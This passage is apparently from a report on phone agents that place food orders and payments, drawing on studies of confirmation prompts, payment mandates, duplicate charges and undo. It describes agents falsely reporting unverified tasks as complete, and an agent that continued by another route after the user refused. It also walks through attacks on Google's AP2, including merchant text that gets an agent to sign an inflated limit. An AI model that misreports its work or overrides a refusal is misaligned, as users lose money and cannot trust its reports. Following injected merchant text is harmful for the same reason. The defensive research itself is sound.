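The volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe actions when they had more information, but they also rejected slightly more legitimate ones. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

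Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. Some violations, such as a prohibited recipient, were visible in the action itself. These are the closest match to a wrong delivery address, and the volunteers still approved 7 of 40.

If 20 of 1,000 pizza orders were wrong, then at the study's rates users would approve about 5 of them with the best prompt and 11 with the short description. They would also reject about 139 correct orders with the best prompt and 82 with the short description. Users might do better than this because they know what they want to eat better than the volunteers knew an invented office task. But the volunteers were looking for problems, and half of the actions they saw had one. Users would have much less reason to look closely if only one order in 50 were wrong.

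The test also assumed that the stated consequence was correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor that produces these statements, it detected 89.2% of violations. When the monitor blocked actions automatically, the share of cases in which one agent caused unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but they support letting a program block clear mismatches and letting the user decide matters of preference.

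More detail about the agent's work doesn't always help people find its mistakes. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors in a long list of the agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster. But Hossain and colleagues point out that in earlier research, a display that sped up error-finding also raised people's false confidence.

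In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks where some results had subtle defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed these defects, and many ran only general checks that could not have revealed them. For the pizza order, a general check might be whether the checkout page looks normal, which it would even with the office address.

### Repeated prompts and standing rules

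Hossain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the actions had run under automatic approval. Some users had switched off prompts altogether because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompts didn't make clear what an action would do.

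Frequent approval is poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that people may approve requests out of habit, fatigue or time pressure. An agent that has received 20 approvals for pizza orders should therefore not treat them as permission to place the next one without asking.

One remedy is to let users set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, a second relied on automatic review by a model, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

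The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for the group that decided every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 had run automatically.

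This result is evidence against the idea that people examine each prompt more carefully when there are fewer. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and 11 prompts are still many more than a pizza order needs. Requiring people to approve every action also gave weak protection, since they still let through about 40% of the unrequested ones.

### When the user is looking elsewhere

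A user may not see an agent's question. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people do while an agent works for a minute or two. They interviewed 12 daily users of agents, then observed 16 other people using agents on a computer to make videos or web applications. In the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits. They read email, messaged their partners and looked at lunch menus.

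Watching the agent work didn't reliably help. One interviewee saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, but most found the running account of its work hard to follow. Another often missed when the agent finished, despite watching for it. The interviewees were experienced users at a large technology company. The agents weren't spending their money, so people might watch a payment more closely. But when an agent takes several minutes to order pizza, the user may not be watching the screen, especially if the agent works in the background.

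Pu and colleagues tried a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made that the user's instructions didn't cover. With the panel, participants left the tab during only 7 of 63 waits, and they were helped to notice gaps in their instructions. But the panel also increased their mental workload, and few people would want to give that much attention to a small order such as a pizza.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu et al., 2026) argues that agents should expect only occasional attention from users. An agent should keep a task available while the user is away, show its state at a glance and request input only when it needs it. It should signal urgent questions more strongly and keep those that can wait quietly accessible. The paper presents a desktop prototype but no user study, so it supports these ideas with argument rather than measurements. It also acknowledges that an agent that asks about every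 ambiguity hands the work back to the user, while one that never asks may act on a wrong assumption.

### Many confirmations or a few

The best argument for frequent confirmations is that mistakes are easier to correct when caught early. If the agent selects the user's office address instead of their home address at step 2, it may then choose a restaurant that doesn't deliver to their home. Asking the user to confirm the address at step 2 would let them correct it before the agent chooses a restaurant, and asking again later would give them another chance to notice the mistake.

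Figures from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough comparison between three short prompts and one full confirmation. Suppose the office address appears on all three prompts during the order. If users missed the mistake 55% of the time at each prompt and their answers were independent, they would miss it at all three 17% of the time, compared with 24% with a full confirmation. But three prompts would take 49 seconds instead of 33, and users would reject 23% of correct orders at least once instead of 14%. The answers also wouldn't be independent, because a user who has approved the office address once will probably do so again. This could easily erase the advantage of asking three times, even before users tire of the prompts.

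*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways to reduce this fatigue. Options such as "always allow" save effort but quietly widen what the agent may do. Approving a whole plan replaces many small questions with one, but a plan for a pizza order can't include a delivery fee that the agent hasn't seen yet. Asking only about risky actions could keep users safe with few interruptions, but the survey found no product that did this.

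At the other extreme, an agent can complete the whole task before the user checks the result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found this to be the dominant practice. It may be good enough for drafting a document, but if the task is to place an order, the user has already paid by the time they check.

How many questions an agent asks also depends on how well it recognises doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. A builder who compares agents only by their success rates would miss this difference, which users would notice.

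For a food order, the evidence favours asking the user only a few times, at well-chosen points. The agent should ask about anything unclear at the start, while the user still has the phone in hand, such as which "Home" to use and whether the $40 includes a tip. During the task, it should interrupt only if the answer changes what it does next, such as when a dish is sold out, and it should combine questions where it can. It should always show one full confirmation immediately before the commit step. A rent payment or a transfer to a new recipient may justify having the user take over, because mistakes there are harder to undo than a wrong food order.

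The agent also has to respect a refusal. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had rejected several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the user taps "Don't order", the agent shouldn't try to order the same pizzas from another restaurant or in another app. If the user doesn't answer, it shouldn't place the order. If the user returns half an hour later, it should read the checkout page again before asking, because the price may have changed or the restaurant may have closed.

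## Tying the approval to the exact payment

When the user taps "Place order for $37" on the confirmation, only the agent receives that answer. The delivery service receives the agent's later tap on the app's own button, which orders whatever the checkout page holds at that moment. A late change in the delivery fee is enough to separate the two:

| Time | Event | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 19:02:10 | The user approves the order | $37 |
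| 19:02:12 | The service raises the delivery fee from $4 to $8 | $41 |
| 19:02:13 | The agent taps "Place order" | $41 |
| 19:02:14 | The service charges the card | $41 |

The user pays $4 more than they approved and $1 more than their limit. The payee or the basket can change in the same way, for example if the service moves the order to another branch. The agent can also reuse an approval. If the screen is slow and the agent taps again, the user pays $74 after approving $37 once.

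Telling the agent in its prompt to keep to the approved total is not enough, because the model can misread or fail to follow the instruction. The controls below work outside the model, in the phone, the bank, the card or the merchant's systems.

### Linking the approval to an amount and a payee

A fingerprint or PIN check stops an agent from paying while the user is away, provided the agent can't pass the check itself. An agent can't supply a fingerprint, but it can type a PIN that it knows or copy a verification code from a text message on the screen. The check also doesn't verify the amount. If the fingerprint only unlocks a saved card, the service can still charge an amount the user didn't expect.

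EU payment law ties approval to the exact payment through a rule called dynamic linking, in Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2018/389. The rule applies when a payment provider uses strong customer authentication, which combines at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. The code it accepts must correspond to the original amount.

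One way to build this is to compute the code as

c = f(k, amount, payee)

where k is a secret key and f is a cryptographic function whose result changes if any input changes. In a European version of the pizza order, the user would approve €37 to restaurant R and the bank would compute c from those values. A charge of €41 would need a different code, and therefore a new approval.

The code doesn't cover the dishes or the delivery address, so an order for two marinaras at the same total, or one going to the office, would pass. If the delivery company collects the payment, the bank's screen may name that company instead of the restaurant, and then an order from the wrong branch would pass too. EU rules also exempt some low-value and low-risk payments from strong authentication, so a pizza order may go through without this check.

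The rule is still in force under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), which the EU is preparing to replace. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote on the replacement for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Caps, merchant limits, single use and expiry

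Other controls limit what a payment method can do, regardless of what the agent requests. A bank or wallet can cap each payment or the total, accept charges only from named merchants, or issue a credential that works only once or that expires. The table shows which of five errors each control would stop in the pizza order if the user had approved a $37 payment to restaurant R.

| Control | Charge of $41 | Charge of $39 | Another payee | Second order for $37 | Office address |
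|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint that only unlocks a saved card | No | No | No | Only if the app asks again | No |
| Authentication linked to amount and payee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if each code works once | No |
| Cap of $40 per payment | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cap of $40 in total | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Limit to restaurant R | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Single-use credential | No | No | No | Yes | No |
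| Expiry after ten minutes | No | No | No | Only after ten minutes | No |

The user approved $37, but a $6 delivery fee brought the charge to $39. They might not mind, since $39 is within their original limit. The builder has to decide whether an approval covers any amount up to that limit or only the exact amount approved, and state this on the confirmation.

None of the controls catches the mistaken office address, because a payment system processes amounts and payees, not deliveries. The earlier comparison of the checkout page with the request has to catch that error.

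A single-use credential stops the second charge only if the agent can't obtain another credential. Caps can also block legitimate payments, such as a taxi fare that rises during the ride. Still, a capped card is practical for agents that work through the screen, because the user can save it in an ordinary delivery app and the cap holds even if the app's owner has done nothing to support agents.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

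Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let merchants and payment companies check what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. The protocol replaces the bare "yes" with two signed records called mandates.

The merchant turns the finished basket into a data record and signs it. A program then computes the record's hash, a short string that in practice changes if anything in the record changes. Both mandates contain this hash, so neither is valid for a different basket.

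| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it authorises | The purchase of one finished basket | The payment for that basket |
| Main contents | The merchant's signed checkout and its hash | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the payment method |
| Who signs, if the user is present | The trusted surface, once the user approves | The trusted surface, once the user approves |
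| Who signs, if the user is absent | The agent, within limits approved earlier | The agent, within limits approved earlier |
| Who verifies | The merchant | The credential provider, the card network where applicable, and the merchant's payment processor |

The credential provider is the company that supplies the payment method, such as a wallet. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves the mandates, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs with the user's key or with the key of a trusted company that provides the agent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids language models in the trusted surface and requires every verification to run in deterministic code, because it treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

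In the pizza order, the delivery service would sign a checkout for $37, and the user would approve mandates containing that checkout's hash. If the fee then rose, the service would have to sign a new checkout for $41, whose hash wouldn't match the one in the mandates. The service would then have to honour the old price or ask for a new approval. A phone agent can't force a delivery service to make this check, but a service that implements AP2 correctly makes it on every order.

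### Limits for an absent user

A user can also approve limits in advance and leave. The trusted surface then signs "open" mandates, which list the limits and the agent's key. When the agent has assembled a basket, it signs the final, "closed" mandates with that key, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the limits.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the available limits. For the pizza order, they could be:

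| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchant and payee | Restaurant R |
| Items | Plain margherita, quantity 2 |
| Amount | At most 4000 cents |
| Expiry | 20 minutes after approval |

A total of $39 would pass and $41 would fail. A drink left over from an earlier order would also fail, because the basket has to match the item list exactly. The buffalo mozzarella pizza would fail too, provided the merchant gives it its own product number.

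An order to the office address would pass, since the documentation defines no limit on where an order goes. Developers can add one, but the merchant has to know how to evaluate it. When the user is present and approves the finished checkout, that approval covers the address only if the merchant includes it in the signed record. AP2 leaves the contents of that record to other standards.

The verifier also has to read the amount limit in the right unit. The documentation defines the limit in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If a verifier read a limit of 4000 as dollars, it would allow an order of up to $4,000 when the user intended a maximum of $40.

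For a repeated purchase, such as pizza every Friday, the user can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The verifier must then keep a running total. An open mandate without these settings is meant for one purchase, and AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last. The agent may not follow that rule, so the verifiers should also record which mandates they have accepted. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. The open mandates in its documentation last an hour, which is longer than a pizza order needs.

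In the EU, an open mandate also fits awkwardly with dynamic linking, because the user agrees to a maximum before the exact amount exists.

### A valid signature on the wrong limit

Signatures protect a mandate from changes after signing, but they can't show that it was right to begin with, because the agent writes the mandate from unsigned menus, product pages and tool results.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) analyses version 0.2 for weaknesses of this kind. It lists 48 threats, rates eight of them as high in at least one of five ways to deploy the protocol, and demonstrates attacks covering all eight on a purpose-built test system.

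In one of the attacks, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 and approves the limits in advance. It proceeds as follows:

1. The agent's developer changes the prompt of a helper model that compares proposed mandates with the request. The helper now accepts deviations that seem justified by the circumstances.
2. A dishonest merchant writes in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
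3. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent's software copies the range into the open mandate and leaves out any limit on the payee.
4. The helper model accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no warning.
5. The trusted surface describes a camera expected to cost $50 and presents the $80 maximum and the missing payee limit as headroom for checkout. The user approves.
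6. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and the agent signs the final mandates.

Every signature is valid and $80 is within the signed limit, so the payment passes verification. The trusted surface also shows the user the $80. The attack relies on the user accepting a plausible explanation, as people who review an agent's actions often do.

This kind of failure doesn't require a hostile merchant. Aviv and colleagues also list the case in which the agent fills in a missing limit instead of asking the user. If a user forgets to state a maximum for the pizzas and the agent writes $100, the signature on that limit will still be valid.

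Their remedies move the decisive comparison out of the model. A merchant's text may state a price but may never raise or remove a limit. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, state plainly when the approval allows any payee, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. For the pizza order, a program would read the $40 limit from the user's request before the agent opens a menu, and the trusted surface would not sign anything higher.

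Two of the other attacks affect checks that users normally rely on. In one, an attacker answers the agent's search for a merchant with an address in which the digit 1 replaces the letter l. If the agent accepts the near match, the transaction silently falls back to version 0.1 and loses the newer protection against reused approvals. In the other, a thief with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent and attaches a false record that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. If the payment companies trust the unsigned record, they skip the real check. Requiring an exact address match would prevent the first attack, and accepting only signed risk data would prevent the second.

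Aviv and colleagues rated reusing a mandate as a medium risk, scoring it 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents could use the same approval at once. Eight outside experts who applied the scoring method chose the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The ratings are therefore fairly reproducible, but they don't show how often the attacks would succeed. There was no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. The camera attack also needs a weakened helper model, a dishonest merchant and an inattentive user.

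The researchers also built a scanner that searches an AP2 system for these weaknesses. It found 14 of the 18 threats in their own test system. One of the four it missed involved information manipulated before signing, so a clean scan wouldn't rule out the camera attack.

### Which phone agents could use mandates

An agent that taps "Place order" in an ordinary app can't use AP2, because the button submits the app's usual order, which has no place for a mandate. AP2 requires the merchant to supply a signed checkout and verify the mandate, and the payment companies have to support it too. Better grounding or deeper access to the phone wouldn't remove these requirements.

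Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, mandates are active only if both the business and the agent's platform declare support for them. The platform then has to produce both mandates for each purchase.

| How the agent pays | Could it use AP2 mandates? |
|---|---|
| Taps "Place order" in an app without AP2 support | No |
| Fills the basket on the screen, then the user pays in the app | It usually doesn't need them |
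| Fills the basket on the screen, then receives a signed checkout for it through a connector | Yes, if the merchant and payment companies support AP2 |
| Shops and pays through connectors | Yes, on the same condition |

Gemini's screen automation belongs in the second row when it stops before payment as intended. The user then approves the finished checkout directly, and according to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the mandates in that case. An agent of the third kind would need the app's owner to expose the basket built on the screen as data.

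Phone makers are well placed to provide the trusted surface because they control the system's dialogs, but they would have to keep the agent from operating it. An agent with permission to generate touches anywhere on the phone could otherwise tap "Approve" on its own mandate, so approval should require a fingerprint or something else the agent can't supply.

### Keeping payment data in fixed variables

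Even without mandates, an agent's builder can prevent the model from altering payment data by having a program copy the card number and amount from memory into the checkout. A language model would write them out again token by token, and could get any digit wrong.

Chua, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs*, built HMASP, a system based on this principle. One language-model agent receives the request and passes it to a supervisor agent for cards or payments. The supervisor passes it to a third agent, which starts a fixed workflow made of ordinary functions. When the workflow needs a card number, it pauses and asks the user. A program checks the answer and stores it in a variable for later steps to read. A fourth agent summarises the result.

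The program checks the card number with the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be divisible by 10. Any single wrong digit makes the check fail, but a valid number for the wrong card passes.

The researchers, from Singapore Management University and Mastercard, tested the system with 1,000 inputs. A quarter were requests to register a card, a quarter to retrieve one and a quarter to pay. The rest were unrelated to payments. A run succeeded if it started the right workflow and saved or retrieved the right information. For the unrelated inputs, it succeeded if it started no workflow. The table shows five of the 11 models.

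| Model | Register a card | Retrieve a card | Pay | Unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.4% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.6% | 35.2% | 39.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 66.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% | 98.8% |
| Magistral-24B | 44.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 failed on 2 of the 750 payment-related inputs. It succeeded on all 250 payment requests, but with a sample of that size, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Chua and colleagues attribute the low scores of Magistral and Llama to requests that stopped at one of the first two levels and never reached the right workflow. Fixed variables can't prevent these failures, because they protect data only once a model has started the correct workflow.

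Chua and colleagues' test doesn't establish their claim that critical information in their system can never be tampered with or hallucinated. They simulated the payment functions, used short requests such as "Take me to payment checkout", and didn't compare the system with a version in which models retype the data. Storing a value in a variable also doesn't correct it if it was wrong to begin with. The researchers plan to replace stored card numbers with harmless stand-ins only in future work, which is one more reason for a phone agent to leave the card in the delivery app.

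The principle still applies to an agent that taps through an app. When the user approves the pizza order, a program can store the values shown on the confirmation, along with an expiry time and a flag that reads "unused". Just before the agent taps to pay, the program compares the stored values with the checkout page. The agent has to ask again if any value differs, the approval has expired, or the flag reads "used".

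The program should set the flag to "used" before the tap. If the agent crashes in between, the approval is used up although no order exists. The user may then have to confirm again, but that is better than paying for a duplicate order.

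## Checking the result and undoing mistakes

After a program marks the user's approval as used and the agent taps "Place order", the app may show an order number, an error message, or the same checkout page with a spinning wheel. The agent still has to find out whether the restaurant has the order and whether the card was charged.

### Why the agent's report is weak evidence

An agent that has mistaken a loading page for a confirmation will report that the pizzas are on the way.

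Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on office tasks with simulated services such as billing and email, and made some requests fail in ways that could lead the agent to repeat an action. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate action. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it did so without listing any action as uncertain. A likely cause in agents that work through screens, described in *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), is that they make a plausible series of clicks and report success without checking that the change was saved.

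Better evidence comes from a page that the agent opens afresh after the tap, or from a company other than the delivery service. The judging instructions in *VeriCUA* (2026) forbid treating a label such as "Done", or a click on "Submit", as evidence by itself. For the pizza order, the main sources are these:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Order placed" page right after the tap | The app accepted the order | Whether the payment went through |
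| Order history, freshly loaded | The service has an order with these items, address and total | The list may be out of date |
| Emailed receipt | The service recorded a charge for these items | It may arrive late or belong to an earlier order |
| Bank notification | The bank approved $37 for this merchant | What the user bought, and whether the charge is final |
| Account balance | Money has left the account or the bank has reserved it | Which purchase caused the change |

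The order history and the bank notification work best together, because one shows whether the order was placed and the other shows whether money was charged. The agent should note the latest order number before placing a new order, so that it doesn't mistake an earlier identical order for the new one. It should also open the bank's or the service's app directly rather than rely on a text message, since a message that reads "Payment failed, please pay again" could come from anyone.

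A separate model can check whether the agent completed its task. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent claimed to have switched on a computer's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent's screenshots didn't settle whether it had, so the verifier opened the system menu itself and found that the agent had failed. A verifier for payments should be able to open the order history and do little else, because one that can tap any button could also tap "Reorder".

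The evidence doesn't always show whether an action worked. An agent that can only report success or failure then has to guess, and a wrong guess can cost the user money. Ying and colleagues give Coati's post-action check five possible results: success, failed, drifted, unexpected and unknown. If Coati can't run its final check, it reports the task as unverified instead of complete.

### The app freezes after "Pay"

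Suppose the wheel is still spinning after 30 seconds. Three things may have happened:

| What happened to the request | Order history now | After a second tap |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the service | No new order | One order, $37 |
| The service placed the order, but its reply got lost | One new order | Two orders, $74 |
| It is still on its way | No new order yet | Two orders, $74 |

When a payment request gets no reply, the request may have failed, it may have gone through but the reply was lost, or it may be late. Retrying without checking charges the user twice in the last two cases. Checking the order history first shows whether the payment went through but the reply was lost, but it can't distinguish a failed request from a late one.

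In Li's tests, the six strongest models nearly always checked the result before retrying, and after a lost reply they created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they created one in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs, because no error appeared and the agents had no reason to check.

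Li proves that better reasoning can't remove the problem of late requests. Suppose an agent checks the history after two minutes and orders again if it finds nothing. That works if the first request failed. But if the first request arrives after three minutes, the agent sees the same history at two minutes, so it orders again and the user pays twice. Waiting longer doesn't solve this unless the service guarantees a limit, because the request could arrive even later. If the service processes every request within Δ seconds and its history lags by at most λ seconds, the agent can safely check Δ + λ seconds after the tap.

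Waiting works when the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that assumed a limit of 120 seconds achieved the right result in 99% of runs. With delays from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that assumed a limit of one hour did so in 84% of runs. The average run then took 50 minutes, longer than most people would wait to confirm a food order.

An order history can make models more likely to repeat an action by mistake. They duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up afterwards but that had no protection against repeats, compared with 13% of those they couldn't look up at all. Models took an empty history to mean that the action hadn't gone through, but when they had no history to check, they asked a person in 87% of cases.

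Automatic retries are even worse. When ordinary software repeated failed requests before the model saw the error, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. Phone agents can contain similar code. Coati, for example, tries a second time when a list item doesn't respond. That is sensible on a menu, but builders should disable anything like it for payment buttons.

In these tests, the agents called functions in simulated services instead of operating phone screens, and the rates depend on the faults Li chose. The instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates from late requests rose from 58% to 71%, so agents may be less careful with an ordinary user's request, which may not include it.

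### Request identifiers that prevent duplicates

Payment services prevent duplicate charges with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to every request for the same payment. The service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't charge again. This also works when the first request is delayed and arrives after the retry, because only one request with a given key can take effect.

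Li also ran the tasks with services that accepted a key for every action, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only when the same request is repeated, and only for a limited time. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that the draft internet standard for these keys lets each service decide how long to keep them. The service treats a retry after that period as a new order.

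*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket)

where the payload is the content of the request and the time bucket is the period in which it falls. This lets a program recompute the key instead of storing it, but it has a weakness near the edge of a bucket. With five-minute buckets, a tap at 19:04:58 and a retry at 19:05:03 get different keys, and the user can pay twice. It is safer to create one random key when the user approves the order and store it with the approval.

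A model shouldn't choose which key to use when retrying after a timeout. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". With the second label, Luna used the invalid key in 11 cases. Two larger models in the same family made no such mistakes.

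Payment systems built for agents don't always require an idempotency key, which lets them recognize a repeated request. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), one interface of the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a standard for purchases through AI assistants, requires a key to complete a checkout, but ACP's MCP version makes it optional. Without a key, repeating the final request can repeat both the payment and the order.

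An agent that taps "Place order" on the screen can't attach a key at all. The app may do so in the background, but the agent can't know whether a second tap will reuse the old key or create a new one. It should therefore proceed in this order:

1. Stop tapping. The app's own "Try again" button may send a new order, and so may reloading a web checkout.
2. Wait briefly for the page to finish, then read it again.
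3. Open the order history and refresh it. If there is a new order, compare it with the approval and don't retry.
4. Look for a new charge in the bank's notifications. If there is a charge but no order, contact the delivery service.
5. If neither appears, wait and repeat steps 3 and 4. An empty list isn't proof that the order failed.
6. Order again only if the service states that the first attempt has ended without an order and can't still go through, or if a connector lets the agent repeat the request with the same key. Otherwise, tell the user that the result is uncertain.

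Step 6 follows the rule Liu and colleagues use to decide whether a retry is justified. Following this rule will sometimes leave the user without pizza even though a second tap would have been harmless. The user may choose to risk being charged twice for a $37 dinner, but the agent shouldn't make that choice for them. A retry also needs a new approval.

### Three classes of actions

If the check finds a mistake, the options depend on the kind of action. The agent can use the app to completely undo a reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsent form. A compensatable action can at best be offset, for example by a refund or a cancellation message. An irreversible action can't be undone or adequately offset by any available means.

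*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A pizza order fails the second and third conditions once the restaurant receives it.

| Step in the pizza order | Class | How to undo it |
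|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the app | Reversible | Close it |
| 2. Select an address | Reversible before the order | Select the old one again |
| 3. Find the restaurant | Reversible | Go back |
| 4–5. Add two pizzas | Reversible before the order | Remove exactly those two |
| 6–7. Read the basket and checkout | Changes nothing | – |
| Remove the default tip at checkout | Reversible before the order | Add it again |
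| 8. Place the order | Compensatable | Cancel it or ask for a refund |
| The restaurant learns the user's address | Irreversible | – |
| 9–10. Wait and read the receipt | Changes nothing | – |

Undoing the reversible steps still takes care. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its original contents but erased another person's later edits. Emptying the basket to undo steps 4 and 5 could likewise remove a drink a family member had added.

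An action can also become harder to undo over time. A user who orders pizza may be able to cancel for free until the restaurant accepts the order, get a partial refund while the pizza is cooking, and get no refund after it has been eaten. An agent should treat a bank transfer to a stranger as irreversible from the start.

Even people who study reversibility find the labels hard to assign. Waghmare and Sufi used a finer, five-level scale to label 536 functions that agents can call. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these labels, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 functions as harder to undo than first labelled. An AI system had proposed most of the review ratings, so the review isn't an independent test, but a builder shouldn't rely on one person's quick judgment of which buttons are safe.

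### Sagas

The idea of compensating for steps comes from databases. A database normally groups changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. A single transaction is impractical for a process that lasts hours or involves several companies. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a process into a "saga", a series of small transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each with a compensating transaction C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁.

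Suppose a user wants pizzas only if a friend can also get a ride to the house. The agent orders the pizzas (T₁) and requests the car (T₂). If no driver is available, T₂ fails and the agent cancels the pizzas (C₁). Unlike a database rollback, cancelling doesn't erase the order. The restaurant has already seen it, may have started baking and may charge a fee. The agent could reduce the damage by requesting the car first, if cancelling a ride is cheaper than cancelling food.

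A phone agent can't directly undo a delivery order, because the order is recorded in the delivery company's database and the charge in the bank's. It can only tap the buttons the app offers, such as "Cancel order" or "Get help", and the company may refuse the request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires explicit authorisation before any action that a later action can't reverse.

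An agent that resets its own memory can repeat a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows, which a program can always roll back by shortening the recorded history, from what it has changed in the world, which a program can roll back only in part. If the agent places an order at step 8, crashes, and restarts from a copy saved at step 7, it has no memory of the order and will place it again. The record of completed payments must therefore be stored outside the saved copy.

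### GoEx and what followed

Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued in *GoEx* (2024) that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a proposed action in advance. They proposed letting a language-model agent act, then showing the user the outcome and offering an undo function. For actions that can't be undone, they recommended "damage confinement", which limits in advance what the agent can reach. They suggested that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank.

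GoEx, a program by Patil and colleagues, can find an undo action in several ways. For a database, it can hold a transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees a clean rollback. For files, it can use version control. For online services, a developer can supply pairs of actions and their opposites, or a language model can write the opposite action, which GoEx saves if it works. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of action. One failed undo may be tolerable for a chat message, but for a payment it leaves the user with the loss they wanted to avoid. Their paper describes a design and reports no error rates.

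GoEx limits damage quite crudely. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request and provides only that service's login details. If the request mentions the delivery app, the agent gets access to that app and not the bank. But the app usually has a saved card that the agent could still charge, so using a card with a spending limit reduces the damage more.

Later work has mostly tried to make compensation more dependable. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to several cooperating agents. It saves each action's inputs and outputs and, if a later action fails, uses them to work out the compensation in the right order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises it for relying on a language model to find the compensating action and fill in its details, since the model can get either wrong. According to Waghmare and Sufi, *POLAR* (2026) checks for a way to undo an action before running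 it, and rejects the action if the chance of undoing it is too low. Such work is still a small part of the field. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### TaskVM

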